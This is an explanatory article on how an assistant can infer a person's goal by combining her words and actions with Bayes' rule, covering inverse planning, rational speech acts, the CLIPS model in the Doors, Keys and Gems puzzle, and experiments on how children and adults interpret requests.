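# Bayesian inference of a speaker's goal from words and actions together

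## How goals can be inferred from behaviour and from speech

Goal inference is working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do and say. Psychologists study it as an ordinary human skill, and computer scientists try to build it into programs and robots that help people. One line of research treats a person's words and actions as evidence about a single hidden goal and combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given new evidence.

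A listener often needs to consider both a speaker's words and her actions to understand an everyday command. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks "Can you hold that door?" The sentence doesn't specify whether she means the door she has just walked past or the one she is walking towards, but a listener can usually tell from where she is heading. Researchers call the person who has the goal, acts on it and gives commands the principal. The assistant is a program or robot in the listener's position. It can't observe the principal's goal, which is the end state she wants, so it has to infer the goal from her actions and her utterance (the words she speaks).

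Bayes' rule needs two ingredients here. The prior is the probability of each possible goal before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given goal were the true one. Multiplying the two for each goal, and then dividing by the total so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the evidence:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(evidence | goal′) × P(goal′)

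Suppose that a colleague is carrying a box down a corridor and can only be heading for the store room or the car park. Boxes mostly go to the store room, so the prior might be 0.7 for the store room and 0.3 for the car park. She then walks past the store-room door. Someone bound for the store room would rarely do that, say with probability 0.1, while someone bound for the car park nearly always would, say with probability 0.9. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood gives 0.07 and 0.27. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.34, which covers all the goals under consideration, gives a posterior of about 0.21 for the store room and 0.79 for the car park, so the car park is now the more likely goal. If she then asks a passer-by to hold "that door", and would be equally likely to say so on either errand, the request multiplies both products by the same number and leaves the odds unchanged.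 The passer-by learns from her words that she wants a door held, and can infer from her walk that she probably means the one to the car park.

### Inverse planning

The 0.1 and the 0.9 in that example are made up. A working theory has to supply such numbers for any goal and any path. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) made the best-known proposal. Planning works out actions from a goal, and inverse planning reverses this. The observer assumes that people pursue their goals roughly efficiently, and looks for the goal that would make the observed path a sensible plan. This assumption predates the model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people explain one another by a principle of rationality, and the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra had found something like it in infants of six to twelve months, who could work out the likely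 goal from the setting and the action, or the likely action from the setting and the goal.

Baker and colleagues turned this into a calculation by describing the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take in each state, and the effects and costs of those actions. In their mazes, a step up, down or sideways has a cost of 1 and a diagonal step has a cost of √2, so an efficient plan is a short path.

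Real people take detours, and the calculation has to tolerate them. The usual device is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose cheaper actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(s, a′))

Here s is the current state, g the goal and a the action. Q(s, a) is the expected cost of reaching g if the agent starts with a, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. The parameter β sets how strongly cost influences the agent's choice. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows it takes the lowest-cost action more consistently.

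The corridor shows what this does to an observer's conclusions. Let the wrong choice at the store-room door (walking past it on the way to the store room, or turning in on the way to the car park) cost 2.2 units more than the right one. The formula then yields these values:

| β | Chance of walking past if bound for the store room | Chance of walking past if bound for the car park | Posterior for the car park |
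|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

So β also determines how much an observer infers from a single step. When β is low, the observer needs to see a long stretch of behaviour before settling on a goal, but a wrong turn misleads it less. When β is high, one step can be enough to settle on a goal, and one careless step by the principal can nearly rule out her true goal. Nobody knows the right β for a stranger, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put a prior over 33 values from 1/8 to 32 and update it from the principal's actions. Her steps are then evidence about how carefully she acts as well as what she wants. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula with a temperature T = 1/β.

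To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The volunteers were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, and they rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. A wall blocked part of the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the wall was solid, volunteers who saw the dot going around it were undecided between A and B. When there was a gap, they rated B much less likely after the same detour, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A model of planning accounts for the shorter route that the dot did not take, without needing any extra rule.

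A model in which the agent may occasionally change its goal matched the volunteers' ratings with a correlation of 0.97, while a model with one fixed goal reached only 0.82. The fixed-goal model could explain a change of direction only as noise, so it fitted best at a β of 0.5, against 2 for the model with changing goals. The 0.97 is less impressive given that a crude rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. The changing-goal model and the crude rule made different predictions in a small set of trials where the latest steps were ambiguous but the whole path was not. In these trials the volunteers used the whole path. After a dot had gone around a wall with a gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule made them about equally likely.

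In a second experiment, volunteers judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The model with changing goals again fitted best, with a correlation of 0.95, against 0.91 for the crude rule and 0.57 for a fixed goal. In a third experiment, 23 volunteers watched a dot take several paths to one goal and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The model that fitted best here allowed a stopover on the way, with a correlation of 0.96, against 0.54 for the model with changing goals. Inverse planning fitted human judgement closely in every experiment, provided that the modeller made the right assumption about what a goal can be, and that assumption was different in the third experiment.

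### Rational speech acts

Speech can be treated in the same way. Rational speech acts is a family of models in which a listener works out a meaning by asking why a speaker would choose those words. Frank and Goodman (2012) proposed the basic version in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. According to *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021), it has three layers of inference. An imaginary literal listener takes a word to fit equally well every object it is true of, a speaker picks words that would help that listener, and a second listener reasons about the speaker. For example, a speaker might say "blue" when the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Taken literally, "blue" fits both blue objects equally well, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. The model weights each word by one over the number of objects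 it applies to. For the blue circle, "blue" gets 1/2 and "circle" gets 1, so the speaker would say "blue" one time in three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both get 1/2, so she would say "blue" half the time. With equal priors, the second listener's posterior is 0.6 for the blue square and 0.4 for the blue circle.

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking 745 people recruited online to place bets. Some bet on which word a speaker would use, and others on which object a speaker meant. A third group bet on the object knowing only that the speaker had used a word they did not know. Their bets measured how much each object stood out by itself, which served as the prior. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets on words and at 0.99 with the bets on objects. The correlation for objects drops to 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted exactly 0 or 100. This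 is the fairer figure, because a literal reading of the word already gets many of those cases right. The prior alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19, so reasoning about the speaker substantially improved the predictions. However, Frank and Goodman had to measure the prior because they had no method for calculating it in advance.

The two theories fit together because they have the same structure. Each starts with a forward model of how a hidden goal or meaning produces something observable, then inverts that model with Bayes' rule. They also share a choice rule. In the supplement to their paper, Frank and Goodman derive the word weights from a speaker who chooses words in proportion to exp(α · U), where U is how informative the word is, minus the effort of saying it. Their α plays the same role as β in the model of actions, and they set it to 1. Ying and colleagues give this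 shared structure as their reason for combining the two theories, since a single posterior can use both actions and words if the same goal produced them.

The basic speech model covers a few words for a few objects, but a command such as "pass me the red key" expresses part of a plan. Later systems, including CLIPS (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), connect the models of speech and action by modelling the plan that the principal has in mind for both parties.

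*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, published in 2015 by a robotics group that included Shawn Squire and Stefanie Tellex, was an early step in that direction. A reward function scores situations or actions by how desirable they are. A robot that turns a command into a reward function has a description of what to achieve, and can plan its own route there from wherever it is. This describes the meaning of a command in the same terms as inverse planning, which explains behaviour by what the agent is trying to achieve. Ying and colleagues list the paper among the work on how an assistant should infer a principal's goal.

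### Doors, Keys and Gems

Many of the studies that combine words and actions use a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems. A single-player version appears in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020). A player moves around a grid and wants one of several gems, some of them behind locked doors. Keys lie around the grid, and opening a door uses up a key. The researchers describe the puzzle in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for the objects, the facts about them, and what each action requires and changes, so that a general-purpose planner can search for solutions.

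Keys make a player's goal harder to infer than it is in an open maze. A player who walks away from every gem may be fetching the key to one of them, so the rule of thumb about the latest direction of movement is of little use. In one of the 2020 examples, the player wants the blue gem and has to go back for a key that the second door requires. Players can also fail to reach their goal. In another example, the player uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem.

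The second case exposes a weakness in Boltzmann rationality. An action that puts a goal permanently out of reach has an infinite cost, so the formula gives it a probability of zero, and an observer who applied the formula strictly would rule out the true goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected in 2020 that this kind of noise ignores the difficulty of planning. They put the randomness in the player's planning instead. Their player looks ahead through a limited number of states, carries out the partial plan it finds, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random from one search to the next. Wasting a key is then an ordinary result of a short search, so the observer can still believe that the player wanted the blue gem. The two-player studies of 2023 and 2024 nevertheless returned to the Boltzmann formula.

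Ying and colleagues adapted the puzzle for a principal and an assistant, played by a human and a robot. Together with the instructions that Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues gave to their human judges, the rules are these:

- The principal wants exactly one of four coloured gems. The assistant cannot pick up gems.
- Both players see the whole map at all times. The assistant does not know which gem the principal wants.
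- A key opens only doors of its own colour, and disappears after one use.
- Either player may collect keys and unlock doors, and one can hand a key to the other when they are next to each other.
- The players can stand on the same square and walk past each other, so neither can block the way.
- A player with nothing useful to do may wait, at 60% of the cost of an ordinary action.

For planning, the researchers also assume that the players take turns, which reduces the number of possible moves without losing the best solution. The principal can speak as well as move, typically to ask for a key or an open door. A gem's colour is unrelated to the colour of the doors in front of it, so a request for a red key gives the assistant no particular reason to think the principal wants the red gem. If there are several red keys on the map, the assistant also does not yet know which one to fetch.

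## The joint model: one goal must explain both the words and the actions

A listener who knew which gem the principal wanted could usually tell which red key she meant, because she would want the one on a sensible route to that gem. CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) infers the gem and the key together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote a program that simulates how a principal gets from a goal to a plan, and from that plan to her steps and words. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to infer her goal from the steps and words it observes. A goal is probable only if the plan for reaching it would have made both her steps and her words likely.

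### Assistance games

The setting is a kind of assistance game, in which two players pursue the principal's goal but only the principal knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined such games for a human and a robot. Each game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and a hidden parameter θ, also drawn at random, which determines how much each outcome is worth to the human. Only the human sees θ, but the robot knows how probable each value was beforehand. Both players then see the state, act, and see what the other did, and both receive the human's reward. Sharing this reward doesn't give the robot the human's desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want any itself.

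Since the human and the robot share a reward, the human can gain by making her wishes clear, even if she gives up some reward from her own actions. In one example, a person makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considers only her own output, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that knew nothing of her tastes would infer from the two paperclips that she strongly prefers them, and would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.04 on her own output to gain 3.2 on the robot's. Plain inverse planning misses this because it assumes that a person acts alone and pursues her goal efficiently.

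Finding the best pair of strategies is hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it is much easier than in cooperative games with hidden information generally, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. An optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its own probabilities for θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still considered exact solutions intractable in general, and doubted that people play as strategically as those solutions require. They fixed one model of how the principal behaves and let the assistant respond to it. The assistant then faces a planning problem in which only the principal's goal is hidden, a kind of partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

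A model of the principal also has to avoid a regress. In a complete version, as Ying and colleagues described it, the assistant infers the goal from what the principal says. The principal foresees this and picks her words to teach the goal. The assistant foresees that too, and asks what a speaker who was trying to teach would have said. They avoided the regress by treating the principal and the assistant as a single group agent with one goal and one joint plan. The idea comes from research on cooperation, where it is called "Imagined We". Each member of a team asks what *we* must want, given what we have done and said so far, and then acts on the answer.

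Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is odd if taken literally, because the principal has no reason to speak if both players already share the plan. They defend it as an approximation that takes little computation, and as a plausible account of how people reason as members of a team. Under this assumption, though, the principal never chooses her words or her route in order to be understood. Her words report part of a plan and her steps carry it out, so the model cannot represent someone who makes one staple to send a signal.

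### From a goal to a command

Suppose a map has three gems. (The map and its numbers are invented.) The blue gem is behind a red door on the left, and red key 1 is near that door. The yellow gem is behind a red door on the right, near red key 2. The green gem is in the open. Either key fits either door, but carrying a key across the map is a long walk. The principal stands in the middle, and the assistant can reach either key.

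The planner works from a PDDL description of the puzzle, which has two parts. The domain lists the types of object, the facts that can hold of them, and the actions. The problem lists the particular objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. PDDL calls an action's requirements its preconditions and the changes it makes its effects. In simplified form, the rule for opening a door might look like this:

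```
(:action unlock
  :parameters   (?who - agent ?k - key ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (has ?who ?k) (locked ?d)
                     (next-to ?who ?d) (same-colour ?k ?d))
  :effect       (and (not (locked ?d)) (not (has ?who ?k))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, so one rule covers every player, key and door. The last line removes the key from the player's hands, because a key works only once. The goal is also a fact, such as the principal having the yellow gem, and a planner looks for a sequence of actions that makes it true. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues released code that includes a PDDL domain and a set of problems for each of their two test environments, the grid puzzle and a simulated household called VirtualHome.

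With the puzzle in this form, the simulated principal starts from a goal. In the grid each gem has the same prior probability. CLIPS then computes a joint plan, written π, for reaching that gem. Strictly speaking π is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every move in every state, so it still applies after somebody makes a mistake. It uses the Boltzmann formula again, now for a pair of moves:

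π(aʰ, aʳ | s) = exp(−β · Q(s, aʰ, aʳ)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(s, ãʰ, ãʳ))

Here aʰ is the human principal's move, aʳ is the robot assistant's, and Q is now their joint cost. A search program estimates Q only for states near the current one and reuses earlier results as the game goes on.

The plan depends on what each action costs, and the costs have to reflect that people often prefer to have things brought to them. If a pick-up cost both players the same, a principal standing near a key should fetch it herself, and a request for it would look irrational. In the grid, CLIPS considers four possible sets of costs, all equally likely at the start. In all four, a pick-up therefore costs the principal 5 and the assistant 1. The sets differ in whether the principal's other actions cost 1 or 2 and whether unlocking a door costs the assistant 1 or 5. Four gems and four sets of costs give sixteen combinations,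 and the assistant works out a plan for each.

The principal's own steps come directly from the plan, and she expects the assistant to carry out its share. The β in the formula allows for some kinds of carelessness but not others. Ying and colleagues noticed with their earlier model that a principal who stood idle for a few extra turns could distort the inference.

In CLIPS, the principal may also speak at any step, with a fixed probability. Because that probability is the same whatever her goal, the mere fact that she spoke is no evidence about what she wants. In Ying and colleagues' earlier model, the principal spoke with probability 0.95 if the plan contained something worth asking for and 0.05 if it didn't, so silence was strong evidence for a goal that needed no help.

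If the principal speaks, the program first simulates the plan for a set number of steps to list the actions she and the assistant are about to take. Most of these are walking, which people wouldn't mention, so CLIPS keeps only the salient actions, which the researchers chose by hand. In the grid, these are picking up a key, handing it over and unlocking a door. The program then forms the command from a random subset of up to K salient actions, where K is 3 in the grid and 4 in VirtualHome. A principal who needs two keys may therefore ask for only one, as people often do.

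The random choice is a rough stand-in for the reasoning speaker in the rational speech acts framework. Ying and colleagues point out that a more thoughtful speaker would consider which plans the listener might expect and mention the actions that distinguish her plan from the others. Their simulated speaker was even cruder in one respect, since she always spoke from the single most efficient plan and mentioned every salient action in it.

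CLIPS writes commands in the same notation as plans, but it removes the names of particular objects and keeps only their descriptions. It also replaces the names of the players with "me" and "you":

```
(handover you me ?key) where (iscolor ?key red)
```

Removing the names makes the command ambiguous. The plan for the blue gem uses red key 1 and the plan for the yellow gem uses red key 2, but both now produce this same command. The program also discards some unlikely commands, including those in which the principal would do everything herself and those that spell out a chain of actions, such as picking up a key and then handing it over.

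### Scoring the words with a language model

The last step turns the command into English, and CLIPS uses a language model to compute the probability of the sentence the principal spoke. The prompt lists example commands, each paired with a sentence that expresses it (18 pairs for the grid, 12 for VirtualHome), and ends with the candidate command. CLIPS then multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of the principal's sentence, given the text before it. The product is P(u | c), the probability of the utterance u given the command c.

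CLIPS repeats this for every candidate command. The language model doesn't have to write anything, and it never receives the map, the principal's steps or the list of gems. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan describes this approach as using language models as likelihood functions within probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so that other software can work back from an outcome to the choices that probably led to it. Earlier Bayesian systems for instructing robots scored commands with bag-of-words models, which ignore word order. A language model can handle far more varied phrasing without special training for the task.

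The assistant hears only the sentence, so it has to allow for every command that might lie behind it:

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

The sum runs over the commands c, and P(c | s, π) is the probability that a principal with plan π in state s would choose c. On the invented map, suppose the plan for the yellow gem allows two commands, "you hand me a red key" and "you pick up a red key", each with probability 0.5. The principal says "Pass me the red key". If the language model gives that sentence probability 0.7 under the handover command and 0.1 under the pick-up command, the likelihood of her words is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The plan for the blue gem produces the same two commands, so its likelihood is also 0.4. The plan for the green gem involves no key, and the language model gives the sentence a probability of only 0.02.

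Real probabilities for whole sentences are much smaller than these, since there are so many ways to ask for a key. Shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change the posterior, because Bayes' rule divides by the total over all goals. Likelihoods of 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.00002 would give the same result. Unusual wording doesn't change the posterior either, as long as it makes the sentence less probable by the same factor under every command. The language model only needs to be accurate about how many times more probable the sentence is under one command than another.

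This is why the choice of language model mattered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions or please users. They used OpenAI's curie, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, for the grid and OpenAI's davinci-002 for VirtualHome. They chose base models because these spread their probability more widely, while the further training tends to make a model overconfident and concentrate its probability on a few phrasings. If one polite phrasing gets nearly all the probability, every other wording gets a tiny probability, and ratios between tiny probabilities can be extreme for reasons unrelated to the principal's goal. Ying and colleagues had also used curie, and reported that it was reasonably well calibrated for scoring sentences, a task that doesn't require the more fluent writing of larger models.

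OpenAI withdrew curie on 4 January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the published grid results exactly, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected davinci-002 to give similar ones. OpenAI then scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Ying and colleagues note that, in principle, any language model that assigns probabilities to strings of text could replace these models.

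Language models can also supply the likelihood for actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a person who sees the target from a different side. For each target the person might have in mind, a language model generates plausible actions and rates how well the person's real actions match them. These ratings replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the robot updates its probabilities as the person places or removes pieces and sends messages. This removes the need to write a formal planner for the task, but the likelihoods then depend on the language model's judgement of what a person would do, whereas CLIPS calculates them from the costs of routes.

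### Combining the evidence

For every pair of a goal g and a plan π, the assistant now has what it needs for the update:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × ∏ P(uₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aₜʰ | sₜ, π)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total over all pairs. P(g, π) is the prior, and ∏ multiplies together one factor for the words and one for the principal's move at each time step t. When she says nothing, the factor for the words is 1. The full formula also includes the probability that the world changes as it did after the players' moves and the probability that she chose to speak, but both are the same for every goal, so they cancel. To find how probable a goal is, the assistant adds up the probabilities of the pairs that share it. CLIPS goes through all the combinations in both test environments, so the calculation is exact for the model as written,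 but this becomes impractical as the number of goals, plans and commands grows.

On the invented map, the principal has taken two steps to the right and asked for the red key. Each step to the right has a probability of 0.3 if she wants the blue gem, 0.6 if she wants the yellow one and 0.5 if she wants the green one, so two steps have probabilities of 0.09, 0.36 and 0.25. We assume each gem has only one plan to keep the sums short.

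| Gem | Likelihood of "Pass me the red key" | Likelihood of two steps right | Posterior from words alone | Posterior from steps alone | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (key 1) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 49% | 13% | 19% |
| Yellow (key 2) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 49% | 51% | 78% |
| Green (no key) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2% | 36% | 3% |

Her words almost completely rule out the green gem but don't distinguish blue from yellow. Her steps favour yellow over blue by four to one but leave green as a serious possibility. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives 0.036 for blue, 0.144 for yellow and 0.005 for green, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.185, gives the last column. The assistant now has a good idea which key she means, although her sentence doesn't distinguish the two keys.

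Multiplying the two likelihoods is valid only if words and actions are independent *given the plan*, so that once the plan is fixed, knowing what the principal said tells the assistant nothing more about where she will step. Words and actions can still be correlated given only the goal. Suppose two equally probable plans reach the yellow gem. In one, the assistant brings the key while the principal walks to the door, so she asks for a key with probability 0.8 and steps right with probability 0.8. In the other, she goes left to fetch a key herself, and both probabilities fall to 0.1. The probability that she both asks and steps right is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.325. Averaging over the plans first gives 0.45 for the request and 0.45 for the step. Multiplying those gives about 0.20, which is too low because it ignores that the same plan makes both the request and the step likely.

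CLIPS handles this correctly by keeping a separate weight for each pair of goal and plan, multiplying each weight by the likelihood of the evidence, and summing the weights for each goal only at the end. In the earlier model of Ying and colleagues, each goal had exactly one plan, as in the table, so independence of words and actions given the plan was the same as independence given the goal.

The assumption fails when an action merely illustrates the words. Suppose the principal says "that red key" and leans towards key 2 as she says it, much as she might point. Ignoring the green gem, suppose also that her words favour yellow over blue by four to one, and that the lean, treated as an ordinary movement, does the same. The formula multiplies these into odds of sixteen to one, or 94% for yellow. But if she would always lean that way while saying those words, the lean adds no information, and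 the correct odds are still four to one, or 80%. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the formula would have to use the probability of the lean given both the plan and the words.

The problem is probably slight in the grid, because the principal can't point and every step carries a penalty. It should matter more for a robot that watches a real person, whose gestures and glances are often part of what they are saying. Giving words and actions separate reliability weights would partly fix this, since neither would always count as full evidence.

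### Why the assistant must ignore its own moves

The update includes the principal's moves but leaves out the assistant's. An outside observer should count both players' moves, since both players are carrying out the joint plan. Ying and colleagues asked people to judge the team from outside, and their model counted both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that earlier models of cooperation also counted both when the observer was one of the players, and they showed how this goes wrong. An assistant that has not yet moved could treat its own inaction as evidence and conclude that the principal must want something that requires no help.

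On the invented map, the error can be large. Suppose the assistant had waited for two turns while the principal took her steps. Under a joint plan for the blue or yellow gem, it should have been heading for a key, so say each wait has a probability of 0.2. Under the plan for the green gem, it has nothing to do, so say each wait has a probability of 0.9. If the assistant counted both waits as evidence, it would multiply the weights for blue and yellow by 0.04 and the weight for green by 0.81. The probability of the green gem would rise from 3% to 36%. Blue and yellow would come out at 13% and 51%, the same as if the principal had never asked for a key. The assistant would then consider green a real possibility and have more reason to keep waiting, and each further wait would push green higher.

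The mistake is to treat the assistant's moves as if they came from the principal's plan, when the assistant chose them without knowing that plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues correct this with the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about causes. Writing do(x) means that someone set x from outside, so x is no longer evidence about its usual causes. A high thermometer reading is normally evidence of a warm room, but not if someone is holding a match to the bulb. Likewise, do(aʳ) means that the assistant's moves are not evidence about the principal's goal, so the likelihood of both moves, P(aʰ, aʳ | s, π), reduces to the likelihood of the principal's move alone, P(aʰ | s, π).

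The assistant's moves still affect what it learns, because they change the state in which the principal acts next. If the assistant sets off for key 1 and she turns back to fetch key 2 herself, her reaction is evidence about her goal, just as her other actions are.

### Choosing what to do

A posterior doesn't determine which key to fetch. CLIPS picks the assistant's move with the lowest expected cost:

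aʳ = argmin Σ wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, aʰ, aʳ)

Here argmin means "the move that makes the sum smallest", wᵢ is the posterior weight of the i-th pair of goal and plan, and Qᵢ is the cost of finishing the game under that plan if the assistant makes the move aʳ. CLIPS makes this choice again at every step, but for the invented map it is simpler to compare whole errands. Suppose reaching the gem costs 6 in total if the assistant brings the right key, 14 if it brings the wrong one, and 8 if the principal wants the green gem and needs no key. The expected cost of fetching key 1 is then 0.19 × 6 + 0.78 × 14 + 0.03 × 8, about 12.3. For key 2 it is 0.19 × 14 + 0.78 × 6 + 0.03 × 8, about 7.6, so the assistant fetches key 2.

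Here the errand with the lowest expected cost also suits the most probable goal, but this isn't always so. In one of the puzzles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built, the principal asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. Behind the first are the two likely goals, a blue gem and a green gem. Unlocking the second is the most efficient choice for the blue gem, which is the more probable goal, but puts the green gem out of reach. An assistant that minimises expected cost unlocks the first door, which keeps both gems within reach. The researchers also tested an assistant that drew one goal at random from the posterior and followed the plan for it, and it opened the second door 66% of the time. Random choice did slightly better in the one grid puzzle where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, because the cost-minimising assistant confidently did the wrong thing while the random one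 sometimes got it right.

POMDP researchers call this rule the Q_MDP approximation. Each Qᵢ is the cost of finishing when both players know the goal, so the rule evaluates every move as if the assistant were about to learn the goal at no cost. As a result, it never acts in order to learn. Suppose the assistant on the invented map could ask which gem the principal wanted, at a cost of 1, and would always get a true answer. It would then bring the right key whenever she needed one, and the expected cost would be 1 + 0.97 × 6 + 0.03 × 8, or about 7.1, compared with 7.6 for guessing. The Q_MDP rule ignores this saving and rates the question no higher than doing nothing at the same cost.

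The CLIPS assistant can't ask questions, so it learns the principal's goal only from what she says and does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the rule with belief-space planning, in which the assistant looks ahead to what it would believe after each possible move and can therefore account for the value of gathering information. They would eventually like it to ask for clarification in plain language.

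## Experiments on how people infer goals from words and actions

The model inside the CLIPS assistant is also a hypothesis about human listeners. It implies that people treat a request as one part of a plan, and infer the plan from both the request and the speaker's actions. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by keeping a request the same, or nearly the same, while changing what the speaker does, knows or can reach. Ying and colleagues, and then Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, tested it more strictly by comparing people's judgements in the grid puzzle with the probabilities that the model calculates.

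### One request in different circumstances

Children seem to make a simple version of the inference before they can say much. In *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests*, Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010) had an adult ask infants for an object without making clear whether she meant the one right in front of her or the one across the room. When her hands were free, the infants took her to mean the distant object, which she needed help to fetch. When her hands were occupied, so that she would have struggled to fetch either, they chose the distant object much less often. According to a summary by the linguist Cheshire (2011), twice as many children fetched the distant object when the adult had a hand free, though not every child made the inference.

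The joint model gives the same result. Suppose (with invented numbers) that when her hands are free, the adult would ask for help with the distant object eight times in ten and with the near one once in ten. Her request favours the distant object by eight to one. With her hands full, she might ask for help with either object eight times in ten, so the request favours neither, and the child has to rely on something else, such as which object is closer. A child who simply liked walking across the room would have fetched the distant object equally often in both conditions.

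Adults take a speaker's situation into account while she is still talking. In *Pragmatic effects on reference resolution in a collaborative task* (Hanna and Tanenhaus, 2004), volunteers helped a cook follow a recipe while a device tracked their eyes. The cook was really a member of the research team. She could reach only the objects in her own area, but the helper could reach those in both areas. She asked for an object by name alone, as in "could you put the cake mix next to the mixing bowl?" Sometimes the only match was in the helper's area, and sometimes there was one in each area. When the cook's hands were empty, the helpers considered only the objects in their own area, since she could have moved anything in hers herself. They considered her objects too only when her hands were full.

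In a seminar presentation of the same title, Faust (2014) reports that there were 12 helpers and that the effect appeared while the cook was still saying the object's name. Faust also points out that the cook's wording varied slightly. She began "And could you" when her hands were empty and "Oh, and first could you" when they were full, and this difference may itself have suggested to the helper that she was busy. The cook wore sunglasses to hide her gaze, but other cues may have reached the helpers. In some of the other instructions, she began to ask the helper for something and then said that she could move it after all. This reinforced the idea that she preferred to move things within her own reach, so the helpers may have learned part of the rule during the session. The experiment shows that listeners can use such a rule within a fraction of a second, but it is weaker evidence that they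 knew the rule beforehand.

Listeners also look for cues in a speaker's behaviour when the words are unclear. The review *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Tatler in which people wearing eye-tracking glasses built a block model under an instructor's guidance. They looked at the instructor's face more often when an instruction was ambiguous and the instructor's gaze could resolve it, and those who looked were more likely to pick the right block. In the joint model, by contrast, the assistant updates on whatever the principal does but never actively looks for cues.

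Barr and Kelly found in 1997 that gaze and pointing can lead listeners to take a plain statement as an indirect request, as Bohn and Frank (2025) report in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*. Bohn and Frank's own six online experiments, with 231 American participants in total, separate the speaker's behaviour from her words more cleanly than the cooking task does. A cartoon animal stands between two tables. One table holds a single unfamiliar object, and the other holds an object of the same kind plus a different one. The animal turns to the table with two objects and asks for something using a made-up word, such as "the dax". If it had wanted the kind of object that is on both tables, it could have made this clear by turning to the table with only that object, so it probably wants the other one.

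In the first experiment, 57 people chose that object about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their choices did not differ reliably between versions in which the animal turned and spoke, pointed and spoke, only pointed or only turned. Another 44 people, who each saw only one of these versions, showed the same pattern. Even the silent versions included some language, because every version showed the same line of text telling participants to give the animal the toy it wanted, without saying which toy.

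The other four experiments kept the animal's words fixed and changed what it knew or why it had turned. Each compared these variants with an ordinary turn and request.

| What was different | People | Chose the expected object | After an ordinary turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier hid the other table from the animal | 40 | 51% | 67% |
| The object on the other table appeared only after the request | 40 (the same people) | 45% | 67% |
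| The animal turned because another animal said "hi" | 30 | 64% | 75% |
| The animal turned because a bell rang | 30 | 59% | 74% |
| A tornado spun the animal round and dropped it facing the table | 30 | 53% | 80% |

When the animal couldn't have known about the alternative, people stopped drawing the inference. The results on intention are less clear, since only the tornado made a reliable difference. Bohn and Frank call the "hi" experiment inconclusive and the bell experiment tentative support, and suggest that people may be sensitive to *how* intentional a movement is. The evidence for this suggestion is little more than the order of three percentages, with 30 people in each experiment.

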